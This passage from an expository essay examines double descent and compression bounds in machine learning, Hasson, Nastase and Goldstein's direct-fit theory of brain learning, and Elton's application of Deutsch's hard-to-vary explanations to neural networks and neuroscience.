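In *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023), Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that the second descent depends on what one counts as a parameter. Belkin and colleagues had also reported it for decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. They first let a single tree grow until it could grow no further, then added parameters by averaging over more trees. Curth and colleagues varied tree size and the number of trees separately. As the trees grew, the error followed an ordinary U or levelled off, and averaging over more trees only lowered it. They could move or remove the peak by starting to average before the tree was fully grown.

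A similar switch occurs in linear regression once there are more inputs than observations. The smallest-norm fit is then equivalent to condensing the inputs, without looking at y, into as many summary features as there are observations, and fitting one weight to each. Adding more inputs improves the summaries but doesn't change the number of fitted weights. When Curth and colleagues plotted the error against a measure of the parameters a model effectively uses on new cases, the curves returned to a U shape. They did not settle whether the same holds for deep networks. Their argument is compatible with very large models predicting well, but it weakens the case that a higher parameter count is itself the cause.

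The objection in Wilson (2025), *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, is that none of this is peculiar to deep learning. Manfred Opper and colleagues had described double descent in 1989. A polynomial with powers up to 150 can fit pure noise perfectly, yet it draws a sensible curve through orderly data if a penalty makes the higher powers costlier. Wilson also holds that theory decades old already covers the shuffled labels. One such result limits the error by how far the trained model can be compressed. For a limit that holds with 95% confidence, it comes to:

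error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √((0.69 × bits + 3) ÷ (2 × examples))

If a network fits 50,000 photographs perfectly and compresses to 1,000 bits, its error on new photographs is at most about 8%. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels must store about 166,000 bits, because each choice among ten categories takes 3.3 bits. The formula then gives a limit above 100%, which correctly guarantees nothing. Real networks do not compress to 1,000 bits, but Wilson cites a refined version of the method that guaranteed an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of weights.

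Sterkenburg and colleagues are less satisfied. They accept that theorems link the simplicity of a whole class of models to good prediction, but they know of none that does so for a single model. How short a description is depends on the language it is written in, and no language is privileged. Wilson's formula does not really answer this objection, because it holds for any coding scheme fixed before seeing the data. A scheme that gave short codes to jagged functions would get the same guarantee if such functions fitted the data. The guarantee is strong when the functions with short codes fit the data, and calling those functions "simple" does not explain why they fit.

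### What carries over to the brain

These results remove one objection to the idea that the brain learns by brute-force fitting, and Hasson and colleagues use them for this purpose. A ten-year-old has lived for about 315 million seconds and has over 300,000 neural connections for each second. By the textbook rule, such a learner should overfit badly. Nobody knows what counts as one observation for a brain, so nobody can calculate g, its ratio of parameters to observations, but a high value would no longer rule out good prediction. The results matter less for some networks that people compare with brains. FaceNet had fewer weights than training photographs, and Wilson notes that many large language models are not over-parameterised.

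A model with more parameters than data still needs a built-in preference, which is partly Chomsky's point. Something other than the data has to determine which of the grammars that fit is learned, just as it has to determine which pair of weights adding up to 2 is learned. In a network, the wiring, the starting weights and the learning rule can determine this without anyone writing down a rule of grammar. Theorems about regression cannot establish whether a general-purpose learner's preferences suit human language or whether evolution had to supply special ones, because that depends on facts about language and brains.

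All of these results also assume that new cases come from the same source as the training data, with each kind of case turning up as often as it did there. Belkin uses this assumption throughout but grants that it has "significant limitations". The shopper's chart may be a good guide to the next mango at the Groningen market but not to a variety from elsewhere that stays green when ripe. People cope with some changes of this kind, for example when they recognise a friend in a caricature after seeing only the real face. Neither double descent nor the shuffled-label experiment bears on how they do this.

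## The direct-fit argument of Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein, 2020

Hasson and colleagues have a different way of dealing with unfamiliar cases. They argue that a learner with enough varied experience seldom meets one.

The direct-fit argument depends on the difference between interpolation, predicting cases that lie among the examples already seen, and extrapolation, predicting cases outside them. A doctor who has weighed thousands of children aged five to ten can estimate a seven-year-old's weight by recalling others of about that age. To estimate a forty-year-old's weight from the same records, the doctor would need a rule for how people grow, and the obvious one, about 3 kg a year, would give well over 100 kg, which is more than most forty-year-olds weigh.

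The range that the examples span is the interpolation zone. An ideal-fit model has few parameters and captures the rule behind the data, so it works outside the zone for as long as the rule holds there. A direct-fit model has more than enough parameters to match its examples, but predicts well only inside the zone. Set out in steps, the argument that the brain is a direct-fit learner runs as follows:

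1. The world that people perceive is orderly, but its order involves too many interacting variables for a short rule to capture.
2. A model with a very large number of parameters can fit such a world from examples. If something restrains it from wild solutions, it also predicts new cases inside the interpolation zone, without modelling the rules that produced the data.
3. Dense and varied sampling widens the zone until it covers nearly everything the learner will meet, so the learner hardly ever needs to extrapolate.
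4. Artificial networks that learn this way can recognise faces and perform some language tasks about as well as people, while models with a few interpretable rules generally cannot.
5. Brains have what such learning requires, namely vast numbers of adjustable connections, rich input and plenty of feedback.
6. Evolution has already shown that a blind fitting process can produce intricate and well-adapted solutions.

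Hasson and colleagues conclude that brains learn to perceive, act and speak by direct fit. Their argument does not strictly prove this, and they call artificial networks only a "proof of concept".

### A network learns a sine curve

The paper's own demonstration uses a sine wave, a curve that rises and falls regularly. The network took in one number, x, and put out a prediction of another, y. Between the two lay three layers of 300 units, with every unit connected to every unit in the next layer. The number of weights is therefore:

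(1 × 300) + (300 × 300) + (300 × 300) + (300 × 1) = 180,600

Hasson and colleagues trained a neural network on 10,000 slightly noisy points from a sine curve, all with x between −5 and 5. The network had about 18 weights for each point, whereas a sine function with one adjustable parameter could have fitted the same curve. They then tested the network on 10,000 new points with x between −15 and 15. Inside the training range, it predicted as accurately as the sine function itself. Outside that range, its predictions were poor because its training score had never depended on its output there.

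The same contrast appears with an even simpler learner, which copies the value of the nearest training point. Suppose the curve is y = sin x and the training points are about 0.001 apart. At x = 2, the right answer is 0.91, and the copied value is off by at most 0.0002, apart from noise. At x = 8, the right answer is 0.99, but the nearest training point is at x = 5, so the copied value is about −0.96.

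In a second version, the curve followed the sine rule only between −5 and 5, and a random process generated the rest. The researchers retrained the same network on 30,000 points between −15 and 15, and it accurately predicted 30,000 new points in that range. The sine function would have failed across two thirds of that range. The task was easy for the network because every new point lay extremely close to points it had trained on. But the result shows why Hasson and colleagues prefer direct fit for a complicated world. It can learn any stable pattern, whether or not the pattern follows a rule.

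They also tested prediction over time with a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one step to the next. It received 100 values from one second of a sine wave and had to predict the next 100. The training waves had frequencies between 2.5 and 4.5 cycles per second, but never exactly 3 or 4. The trained network correctly continued waves of 3 and 4 cycles per second but failed at 1, 2, 5 and 6. Anyone who understood that waves repeat could have continued all six, because one second contains at least one full cycle of each.

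A network with a different design, such as one whose units computed sine waves, could in principle continue the curve indefinitely. Hasson and colleagues accept that changing the architecture can help with a particular task, but they doubt it would solve extrapolation in general. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every possible problem.

### Five conditions

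A large network can also memorise nonsense, as the shuffled-label experiments showed. Hasson and colleagues therefore list five conditions that a large model must meet to predict new cases.

Direct fit requires a structured world. Faces, for example, change slowly and keep enough of their features for people to recognise them about 97% of the time across different situations. If those features changed every week, past experience would be far less useful.

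Experience must also sample that structure densely and widely. A model trained only on front views of faces will do poorly on profiles, and one trained on a single person's face cannot recognise anyone else.

The model needs a high-dimensional code, in which many units represent each feature and each unit helps to represent many features. Similar inputs then get similar codes, so the model can treat a new face like known faces with similar codes, and losing a few units does little harm. The requirement that each unit help to represent many features may be too strong. The 2026 studies of language models found that most units have one dominant role, and a code can have many dimensions even if each unit has only one role.

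A network needs a training objective that leads it to learn something useful. A set of 10,000 face photographs has 2^10,000 possible subsets. A network could learn to group the photographs by identity or by eyelash length, but only grouping by identity would help anyone live among other people.

The last condition is regularisation, which means anything that steers training away from extreme solutions, such as a penalty on large weights. Hasson and colleagues suggest that in animals the genome may provide much of this regularisation. "Brute force" is therefore a slightly misleading name for the theory, since size and data are not enough without a good objective and suitable regularisation.

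### Faces and words

FaceNet trained on only about 25 photographs of each person, yet it could recognise people who were not in its training set. Hasson and colleagues attribute this to the breadth of its training. If the examples cover faces of nearly every kind, in every sort of light and pose, then a stranger's face will fall within the range they cover.

On this account, a narrower training set should produce a narrower ability. If the same network were trained only on Western faces, it should do badly on East Asian ones. People similarly find it harder to recognise faces from racial groups they have rarely met, which is known as the "other-race effect".

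Hasson and colleagues also predict that FaceNet would perform more like a person if it were trained on a few million photographs of 5,000 people, roughly the number of faces a person knows. With three million photographs, it would have 600 of each person instead of 25. It should then recognise those people well and strangers less well, which fits Hasson and colleagues' view that humans are experts only on the faces they know. A network trained on just 20 people, as in a laboratory experiment, should recognise new photographs of those 20 and hardly anyone else.

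These predictions are valuable because they link errors to experience. If everyone were born with a complete model of the human face, we would not expect an other-race effect. But a learner that worked out rules from Western faces might also learn rules that work poorly for other faces. The effect is therefore good evidence that experience matters, but much weaker evidence about how the brain uses it.

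The paper's other case is GPT-2, a 48-layer model trained on 40 gigabytes of text. Although it had learned only to predict the next word, it could also answer questions, summarise and translate, and it approached human performance on some tasks. Hasson and colleagues think prediction is a plausible objective for a brain, because listeners of any age find out what the next word is without a teacher. They also grant that GPT-2 learns from a much narrower context than people do. It cannot see, act or interact socially, and it cannot combine what it learns over hours and days as people can.

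In describing GPT-2, Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein wrongly present transformers, the family of networks it belongs to, as a coupled encoder and decoder. This was the design of the original transformer, built in 2017 for translation. The encoder processed a whole sentence in one language, and the decoder used the encoder's output to produce the translation word by word. GPT-2 has only a decoder, so at each point it can use earlier words but not later ones. The mistake does not damage the argument. If anything, the actual design puts GPT-2 closer to the position of a listener, who has not heard the rest of the sentence either.

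### Evolution and the glass box

Much of the appeal of direct fit comes from a comparison with natural selection. Natural selection explains how wings came to suit flight without the knowing designer they once seemed to require. Organisms vary, pass on their traits and leave more descendants if those traits suit their surroundings. Hasson and colleagues argue that learning can likewise work without understanding. Neural connections preserve what has worked within a lifetime, as genes do over generations, and an objective function favours useful changes to the weights much as selection favours useful traits. Just as an animal may die outside its habitat, a network fails outside its interpolation zone.

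Later that year, the same three researchers wrote in *Keep it real* (Nastase, Goldstein and Hasson, 2020) that "the brain does not operate like a scientist", because guiding behaviour does not require the kind of understanding that scientists want.

The comparison between evolution and learning is loose in places. Mutations happen whether or not they help, whereas backpropagation calculates which way each weight should change to reduce error. Hasson and colleagues also match the variety of organisms in evolution to the variety of examples in learning, but organisms are candidate solutions and examples are part of the problem. The comparison does establish that a process can solve a problem without understanding it, but not that the brain learns by such a process.

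Hasson and colleagues also answer critics who call large networks "black boxes", meaning that they give correct outputs without revealing how. They call the networks "glass boxes" because engineers choose the architecture, the learning rule and the objective, and can inspect the training data and every weight. Engineers don't find a short set of rules that a person could follow, but Hasson and colleagues think it is a mistake to insist on one. Biologists cannot predict which species will exist in a million years, yet nobody concludes that they don't understand evolution.

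This reply works better for artificial networks than for brains. Nobody can read all the connection strengths in a living brain, and neuroscientists are trying to discover its learning rules and objectives. Even with an artificial network, an engineer who can print out every weight may be unable to say why it mistakes one particular person for another.

In *If deep learning is the answer, then what is the question?*, Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield (2020) raise a related objection to the direct-fit paper. They ask how neuroscientists can form new hypotheses to test if the brain's computations emerge from blind optimisation. They attribute to Hasson and colleagues the view that neural systems are "fundamentally uninterpretable". This is an overstatement, since Hasson and colleagues propose to explain networks through their architecture, learning rule and objective. But the objection applies to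 that proposal too because, as Saxe and colleagues point out, researchers have few principles for choosing between designs, and trying one after another looks much like ordinary AI research.

They recommend studying networks simple enough to analyse mathematically. One kind has several layers, but each unit only multiplies and adds, without the function f that units normally apply. When such a network learns which properties go with which things, it separates animals from plants before it separates roses from daisies. It learns in sudden stages and makes temporary mistakes like those of children who think that worms have bones. For these networks, the mathematics gives an explanation that people can follow. The broad distinctions come first because the network learns the strongest correlations in the data first, and in this case they mark those distinctions. The stages appear only in networks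 with more than one layer of weights, even though a single layer would end up with the same answers.

Nastase and colleagues still see a use for controlled experiments, but they want hypotheses to come from problems that brains face outside the laboratory. To separate the brain's handling of pronunciation from its handling of meaning, for example, many researchers would compare responses to lists of words and non-words. Nastase and colleagues would instead play natural speech and test how well a model of pronunciation and a model of meaning each predict the brain's activity.

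### What the argument rejects, and what it keeps

According to Hasson and colleagues, cognitive scientists dismissed learning by direct fit because they assumed that the brain's computing resources are scarce, that its input is too poor and that it gets too little feedback.

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein cite the brain's enormous number of connections as evidence against the view that its computing capacity is scarce. They accept that wiring and energy constrain the brain, but argue that its methods of computing are too poorly understood for anyone to conclude that it lacks capacity. In support, they cite Levy and colleagues' estimate that a single picture activates many millions of neurons.

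Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein also think that the input people learn from is much richer than it seems. A person may see thousands of examples of an everyday category in a year, each from thousands of angles, and a child hears several million words. But the amount of input does not fully answer Chomsky, because his argument was also about what those words reveal about grammar.

People get much of their feedback without a teacher. A toddler learning to walk knows at once when she has fallen. Anyone can guess what will happen next in a scene or a sentence and then find out. Other people provide further guidance, for example by naming things.

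The name "direct fit" comes from Gibson's phrase "direct perception". Hasson and colleagues see Gibson's affordances as a guide to an animal's objective functions, since both concern what the animal needs to do. Critics had found his theory vague because it lacked a working computational model. Trained networks could serve as one, because they learn to map an image to a useful response without first reconstructing the scene.

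Direct fit only partly matches Gibson's account of perception. His perceivers move and act, whereas FaceNet receives cropped still photographs. Its 128-number embedding also looks rather like the internal description that he wanted to do without. Warren's electric fish judges distance by a single ratio, which a scientist can write down. If perception generally worked like that, a model with few parameters could explain it, and direct fit would only be an indirect way of finding the ratio.

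Hasson and colleagues accept that evolution shapes the body and senses, such as a bat's echolocation, and the architecture of the brain's circuits. It can also set connections in advance, as it largely does in the retina. They do not think the brain starts as a blank slate, but they doubt that children need inborn knowledge of particular subjects, such as grammar, number or the permanence of objects. They argue that building in such knowledge would be inefficient if children can learn it from the world.

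These concessions are reasonable, but they make the theory harder to test. Hasson and colleagues describe evolution as a fitting process. Even an inborn grammar would then be a product of fitting, over many generations instead of one childhood. Evidence for such a grammar would count against their account of how children learn, but not against the broader claim that blind fitting produced human language ability.

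### From what networks can do to what brains do

Even if all six steps of the argument are true, it doesn't follow that brains learn by direct fit. Brains and artificial neural networks could produce similar results in different ways, as birds and propeller planes do when they fly.

Comparing the network's activity with the brain's can help, but a good match is not decisive. Doerig and colleagues, who defend network models without discussing the direct-fit paper, warn that networks built very differently from the brain can still predict behaviour or the activity of some brain areas. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021) report that diverse networks all predict activity in the human inferior temporal cortex well, after training and fitting.

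According to Saxe and colleagues, the best image-recognition networks explained about 60% of the variance in the responses of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, but networks that were much worse at recognition explained only 5% less. In an fMRI study, trained networks predicted activity in most visual regions only about 5 to 10% more accurately than networks with random weights. Much of the match between networks and brains therefore seems to come from the images and the architecture rather than from learning.

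Doerig and colleagues want researchers to compare networks with people at several levels, including errors, reaction times, development and brain activity. Saxe and colleagues also propose tests of the brain's learning rule. Suppose someone practises telling whether stripes tilt slightly to the left or right of a certain angle. If the brain learns by gradient descent, the error-reducing method that trains most artificial networks, the neurons most informative about the tilt should change most. Under simple Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, the most active neurons should change most.

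A neuron that prefers exactly the angle in question fires hard, but its rate barely changes when the stripes tilt a little, so neurons that prefer neighbouring angles carry more information about the tilt because their rates change much more, even though they fire less. Saxe and colleagues report that practice sharpens the responses of the most informative neurons most strongly, as gradient descent predicts. This is better evidence about how brains learn than a network's score on a task. But Hebbian learning is also a kind of gradual adjustment, so the test distinguishes between ways of fitting more than it tests whether the brain fits at all.

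Hasson and colleagues argue more convincingly against claims of impossibility. Chomsky claimed that no general procedure could arrive at a grammar from what a child hears. A single procedure that did so would refute him, whether or not the brain used it. GPT-2 made his claim much harder to take for granted, but did not quite refute it, because it learned from far more language than any child hears.

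They can also point out that in many domains, artificial networks were the only working models that performed about as well as people in 2020. That was a good reason to take direct fit seriously, although programmers' limits, more than the brain's, may explain why no rule-based program could recognise faces.

### Where the interpolation zone ends

The argument relies heavily on the interpolation zone, so it matters whether anyone can say in advance what lies inside it. This is easy for the sine curve, where the zone runs from −5 to 5. It is harder in the version over time, where the network received lists of 100 numbers rather than frequencies. The researchers could define that zone as 2.5 to 4.5 cycles per second because they knew the rule that had generated the waves.

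For photographs of faces, nobody knows such a rule. Researchers could instead define the zone by the network's own embedding, but this depends on how training turns out, so they could not draw the boundary beforehand. They might then decide whether a face was inside the zone by checking whether the network recognised it. That would make the theory consistent with any result, so nobody could use it to predict which faces the network would recognise.

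Researchers can avoid this circularity by naming a dimension in advance and leaving part of its range out of the training set. For example, they can train a network without profile views of faces and then test it on profiles. The other-race prediction has the same form. But such tests require the sort of simple, interpretable variable that Hasson and colleagues distrust as a description of how the brain works.

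It is harder to tell whether a new combination of familiar features lies inside the zone. Suppose the training set contains Western faces from the front and in profile, but East Asian faces only from the front. An East Asian profile seems to lie inside the zone if each feature is considered separately, since the training set includes both East Asian faces and profiles. But if the three kinds of training example are plotted at (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), the new case is at (1, 1), outside the triangle they form. The paper defines the zone as the region that the training samples span, which could mean either. The ambiguity matters most for language, where people constantly combine familiar words in new ways.

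Dense sampling also means something different in real life than it does for the sine curve. On a line, 10,000 points put every new case within 0.0005 of an old one. The same spacing would take 100 million points in a square and a trillion in a cube. Hasson and colleagues suggest that faces vary along 100 dimensions or more. Even one example for every combination of high and low values would take 2¹⁰⁰ photographs, or about 10³⁰, and FaceNet had 200 million. FaceNet's examples therefore cannot be dense as the points on the curve are. Its success must depend on regularities that let it bridge very large gaps between examples, and calling this interpolation does not explain how.

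Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein's best reply is that people also do badly in unfamiliar situations. In written comments for TechTalks' *Artificial neural networks are more similar to the brain than they get credit for* (2020), Hasson and Nastase noted that many people "fail spectacularly" the first time they drive in snow. They were responding to the "long tail" problem, which is that training data seldom include many rare cases, such as a chair seen from a strange angle. They regard this as partly a problem of sampling. Collecting more photographs won't help much, because most will show ordinary chairs from ordinary angles. Animals sample more cleverly because they seek out new things and move to get a better view.

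This reply leads to the useful prediction that people should make the most errors where they have the least experience. But even if people and networks fail in the same situations, they may not work the same way, because a driver who relied on rules learned on dry roads would skid too. People also cope with some settings that seem very new. Saxe and colleagues give the example of a traveller in a foreign city who doesn't know the language, coins or customs but gets by with general concepts such as greeting, taxi and map. Hasson and Nastase could answer that this city falls within the range of cities the traveller has already seen. It is hard to say who is right without an independent way to define the boundary of the interpolation zone. Hasson and Nastase do concede to TechTalks that people truly extrapolate when they apply calculus to new problems or discover a law of physics from a few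 observations.

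## Elton's version: easy-to-vary models and hard-to-vary explanations, 2020

Daniel Elton, who was then working on AI for medical imaging at the US National Institutes of Health, was mainly interested in the discovery of physical laws, which Hasson and Nastase conceded to be true extrapolation. Elton had already adopted the direct-fit view that networks interpolate between nearby examples in *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI* (2020), and concluded that they had "no hope" of predicting cases outside their training data. Later that year, in *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (2020), he asked why scientific theories can predict such cases when networks cannot. In 1915 Einstein worked out how far the sun's gravity should bend starlight, and astronomers confirmed it at an eclipse in 1919. By contrast, a model that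 Elton's team had trained on explosives and propellants predicted that a sugar molecule would have a high explosive energy.

Elton took his answer from the physicist David Deutsch. Deutsch holds that good scientific theories are hard to vary, meaning that changing any part of one ruins it.

### The myth and the tilt

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that scientists invent theories as conjectures, which tests can refute but never confirm. Deutsch (2009), in *A new way to explain explanation*, accepts this but thinks being testable is not enough, because myths can be testable too. In one Greek myth, a marriage contract forces the goddess Persephone to return to the underworld every year, and winter comes because her mother Demeter is sad. If so, winter should come everywhere on Earth at once, but Australia is warmest when Greece is coldest.

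A Greek who learned this could easily have rescued the myth by adding that Demeter banishes heat to the other hemisphere. The plot is just as easy to change. In a variant Deutsch made up, Persephone escapes, and each spring she takes revenge on the god of the underworld by cooling his realm, which pushes warm air up to the surface. This nearly opposite story explains the same seasons, and observing them gives no reason to prefer either version.

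The modern explanation of the seasons is that the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans towards the sun for half the year. It relies on facts that people can check without observing the seasons, such as the fact that a surface warms up less when it is turned away from a source of heat. If Greece and Australia had turned out to have summer at the same time, no small change to the tilt could have made the theory fit.

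Deutsch calls a theory's success beyond the cases it was made for its "reach". The link with being hard to vary is easiest to see in numbers. The height of the noon sun depends on how far north or south the observer is from the place where the sun is directly overhead:

noon height = 90° − difference in latitude

Because the Earth's axis tilts by 23.4°, the sun is overhead at 23.4° north in June and 23.4° south in December. In Athens, at 38° north, the noon sun stands 75.4° high in June and 28.6° in December. An Athenian who measured those two heights could halve the difference to get the tilt, then use it to calculate that the heights in Sydney, at 34° south, must be 32.6° in June and 79.4° in December. The geometry can't be adjusted to give other heights. The amended myth fits Australia's seasons once they are known, but it could not have predicted these figures.

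A theory can be hard to vary and still be wrong. Newton's theory of gravity, for example, was hard to vary but slightly mispredicted Mercury's orbit. Deutsch (2016), in *The logic of experimental tests, particularly of Everettian quantum theory*, grants that a good explanation may be less true than a bad one, because its quality depends partly on what else people know at the time. He declines to give precise criteria, but writes that an explanation is bad if it seems not to account for what it should explain, if it seems to conflict with otherwise good explanations, or if it "could easily be adapted to account for anything". *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations*, a 2024 paper that builds on Elton's work, states that being hard to vary gives theories their reach, but a few famous successes are weak evidence for a general law.

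The hard-to-vary criterion may also be closer to simplicity than Deutsch allows. He rejects simplicity as a test because "Demeter did it" is simple but very easy to vary. But that sentence is short only because it predicts so little. A version that predicted the temperature for every month and place would have to list every temperature, so it would not be simple.

### Two measures that nobody can compute

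Elton compares a theory with a network by treating both as functions that turn observations into predictions. He distinguishes two kinds of variability. Internal variability is how much someone can change a model without changing its predictions, for example by replacing Demeter with another god. Elton proposes to measure it by the size of the Rashomon set, which contains all the models of a given kind whose error is within a small margin of the best model's.

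In an example from Elton's earlier paper, researchers repeatedly trained a network to detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, changing only the random starting weights between some of the runs. The trained networks were about equally accurate, but images showing what they relied on differed from run to run.

For some simple models, researchers can count the whole set. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) lists methods for small decision trees and a formula for one kind of regression. No such method exists for neural networks. Their weights vary continuously, so the set is infinite, as in the earlier one-observation example, where infinitely many pairs of weights add up to 2. Measuring the set's volume would require mapping the error across millions of dimensions. According to *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025), researchers search for members of the set or sample them,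 for instance by retraining from new random starts. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls the result an "empirical Rashomon set" because it includes only the good models that the chosen training methods reach.

Even an exact count would be hard to interpret. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. The sine-wave network of Hasson and colleagues had three layers of 300 units, so its units can be arranged in about 10¹⁸⁴³ ways without changing its predictions. These arrangements are all versions of one account of the curve, whereas different gods are rival accounts of winter. The count would also include models that disagree about new cases, as the exact fits in the two-weight example did, so it wouldn't quite measure what Elton defined.

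External variability is how much a model must change to fit new data. Elton would measure it by the length of the shortest program that turns the trained model into one that reproduces the new data. For example, the tilt theory can predict the height of the noon sun on Mars once the tilt is changed from 23.4° to 25.2°. Specifying the three new digits takes about 10 bits. Replacing all 140 million weights of FaceNet, at 32 bits each, would take about 4.5 billion bits, unless a shorter program could generate them.

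Elton acknowledges that no procedure can find this shortest length in every case. If a program could find it for any text, a slightly longer program could use it to search for the first text that needs at least a billion bits and print that text. But this second program would be far shorter than a billion bits, so the text would not need a billion bits.

Researchers can still set an upper limit on the length of the shortest change that works, because it can be no longer than any working change they find. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), updates often smaller than a kilobyte brought large language models close to what full retraining achieves on certain tasks. This worked well only with large models and with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its answers are right. Results also varied between models in *How Low Can You Go* (2026), where training just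 four parameters raised the scores of Qwen models by up to 8.5 points on a maths test, while training four or fewer changed the scores of a Llama, a Mistral and a DeepSeek model by at most 1.9 points on the two main tasks. The models that improved may already have had most of the ability, in which case the maths problems were hardly new data for them.

Elton's measure also gives a strange result for the seasons. The table shows how much each explanation would have to change under two possible discoveries about Australia.

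| | Seasons opposite to Greece's (true) | Seasons the same as Greece's (imagined) |
|---|---|---|
| Tilt theory | No change | A new theory |
| Original myth | One added sentence | No change |

Deutsch thinks it a strength of the tilt theory that the imagined discovery would have destroyed it. Elton, however, prefers theories that need little change to fit new data, so that discovery would have favoured the myth. He avoids this by suggesting that the data should come only from real physical phenomena. The tilt theory then scores well because it already predicts the new data correctly. But that is what reach means, so Elton's measure cannot show that theories have reach because they are hard to vary.

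### Two processes in the brain

Elton suggests that the brain learns by two processes. The first starts with random connections and gradually adjusts them to fit sensory data, much as training adjusts a neural network. Elton attributes perception, control of movement and possibly a large part of language to this fitting of easy-to-vary models. The second process, which produces both scientific and everyday explanations, starts from existing ideas, forms a conjecture and discards it whole if experience refutes it. Elton matches the first process with System 1 and the second with System 2.

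In one of Elton's examples, people who know nothing about the body can learn from experience that aspirin helps with headaches. In another, someone dilutes hot sauce tenfold, ten times over. Hardly anyone has tasted the result, yet people can work out that it contains one part sauce in ten billion and will taste of water. Elton thinks they need an explanatory theory to do this.

Within a year, Elton had made the distinction between the two processes less clear. In *Induction, Popper, and machine learning*, Nielson and Elton (2021) argued that gradient descent is itself a process of variation and selection, because it measures the error of one set of weights and uses the slope to move to a better one. Their definition also covers a paramecium that tries different directions until it finds one that isn't blocked. It covers linear regression if a computer finds the weights by gradient descent,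 but not if it solves the equations directly. Since both methods can give the same answer, the way a model was found cannot explain how far it reaches. A more promising difference is that fitting usually changes numbers within a fixed form, whereas a scientist can change the form itself.

One system can also combine both processes. *Explanatory Learning* (2022) describes a deep learning model based on Popper's and Deutsch's principles. During testing, the model keeps or rejects each conjecture as new data come in, without adjusting it.

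Elton thinks that fitting sense data could not have produced a human ability to create hard-to-vary explanations. He therefore conjectures that any such ability must come from the genes, and that evolution stumbled on it. This conjecture is only as strong as his assumption about fitting. He estimates that the genome can pass on about 200 megabytes (1.6 billion bits) of information that might shape the brain. That could be enough for a general method of thinking, but by his figures it is about 250,000 times too little to set every connection in the brain.

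Deutsch's talk suggests that culture matters as well. He says people had brains of essentially the same design for a hundred thousand years but made almost no progress until the Scientific Revolution. Even if genes supply the capacity to invent explanations, people may have to learn from one another to prefer the ones that are hard to vary.

Elton also concluded that if the brain works entirely by fitting, larger networks and more data should be enough to reach human-level intelligence, so it will arrive sooner. If people also depend on hard-to-vary explanations, programmers must first find out how to make a machine produce them. Elton thinks this accounts for much of the disagreement between Deutsch and other experts over when human-level AI will arrive. *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy, and implications for science* (2024) reports that Deutsch expects human-level AI to first need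 a breakthrough in philosophy about how people form explanations.

Neither half of this inference is secure. A brain that only fits data might still rely on wiring that took evolution hundreds of millions of years to find, and larger networks would not automatically have that wiring. An AI system might also produce explanations in a different way from people, as Elton allows when he compares planes with birds. He was less cautious about deep learning, and wrote that certain forms of extrapolation would "always be out of reach" for it. AI systems have since become able to prove major theorems, which severely tests that claim.

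### Counting neurons and bits

Elton gives two main arguments that much of the brain learns by fitting. The first is based on Levy and colleagues' figure of two hundred million neurons responding to one picture. He infers from this figure that the brain learns to perceive objects, and possibly learns much of language, by fitting large models to sensory data.

The inference fails whatever the exact number is, because researchers can't tell from a count of active neurons how their connections were set. Almost any picture excites millions of cells in the retina, for example, yet Hasson and colleagues accept that evolution largely sets the connections there in advance. Researchers need to compare people or animals with different experience to find out whether experience set the connections. The other-race effect, which Elton also cites, is evidence of this kind and much more relevant than the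 neuron count.

His second argument answers the old objection that the senses deliver too little data to set so many connections. Elton starts with the number of neurons, the average number of synapses (connections) per neuron and the information that each synapse can store:

8.6 × 10¹⁰ neurons × 1,000 synapses × 4.7 bits ≈ 4 × 10¹⁴ bits

A synapse with 4.7 bits can take about 26 distinguishable strengths. Elton cites an estimate that the visual system can carry 10⁷ bits per second. Much of that is redundant, so he assumes that useful information arrives 100 times more slowly, at 10⁵ bits per second. The two rates give very different learning times:

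4 × 10¹⁴ ÷ 10⁵ = 4 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 130 years

4 × 10¹⁴ ÷ 10⁷ = 4 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 1.3 years

Elton gives only the longer time, 133 years, and calls learning at this rate "theoretically possible", although nobody has lived that long. By the age of ten, a child would have received about 8% of the necessary bits, even if the data never stopped during sleep. Taken at face value, the calculation supports the objection Elton uses it to answer. It would count against the objection at the raw rate, so the result depends on a guess about redundancy. The calculation also leaves out which neurons connect to which, although Elton considers this arguably much more important than the strengths of the connections.

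In any case, the calculation wrongly assumes that a learner needs enough data to fix every weight. An over-parameterised model does not. The weights of the network that Zhang and colleagues trained take up about 53 million bits, at 32 bits per weight, and the labels it had to match contained only about 0.3% of that. The photographs contained far more, but the network did not have to reproduce them. It still labelled most new photographs correctly.

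A child's brain could also predict well even if the data only loosely determined most of its connections, so we cannot tell by counting bits whether the child's experience is enough. For language, a more useful comparison is Elton's estimate that GPT-3 trained on 3,000 times as many words as a child may hear by age ten.

### A trained network or its whole family

Elton points out that applying Deutsch's criterion requires first specifying which alternatives count, because enough edits can turn any explanation into any other. For networks, he suggests taking all models with the same architecture and number of parameters as the alternatives. More parameters allow more functions, so a large network is easier to vary. In the shuffled-label experiments, the same architecture fitted both the correct labels and random ones, which shows how flexible such a family can be.

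A trained network is only one member of that family. Its weights are fixed, so it gives a definite answer to every photograph, and if the world changes, it keeps giving the old answers until somebody retrains it. Elton's own example of a highly flexible model is a network "bundled with an optimizer", meaning a network together with the procedure that trains it. Comparing this bundle with the finished tilt theory is misleading, because the tilt theory also belongs to a very flexible family, geometrical models of the heavens, in which ancient astronomers could fit almost any planetary motion by adding circles to circles. It would be fairer to compare a trained network with a finished theory, or network training with scientific research.

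A later definition makes it possible to ask whether a single model is hard to vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, give each explanation a score:

score = log(probability of the data, given the explanation) − complexity

An explanation is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum, where no small edit improves the score. In the example with two weights, one could use the squared error for the first term and a small penalty on large weights for the second:

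score = −(2 − w₁ − w₂)² − 0.01 × (w₁² + w₂²)

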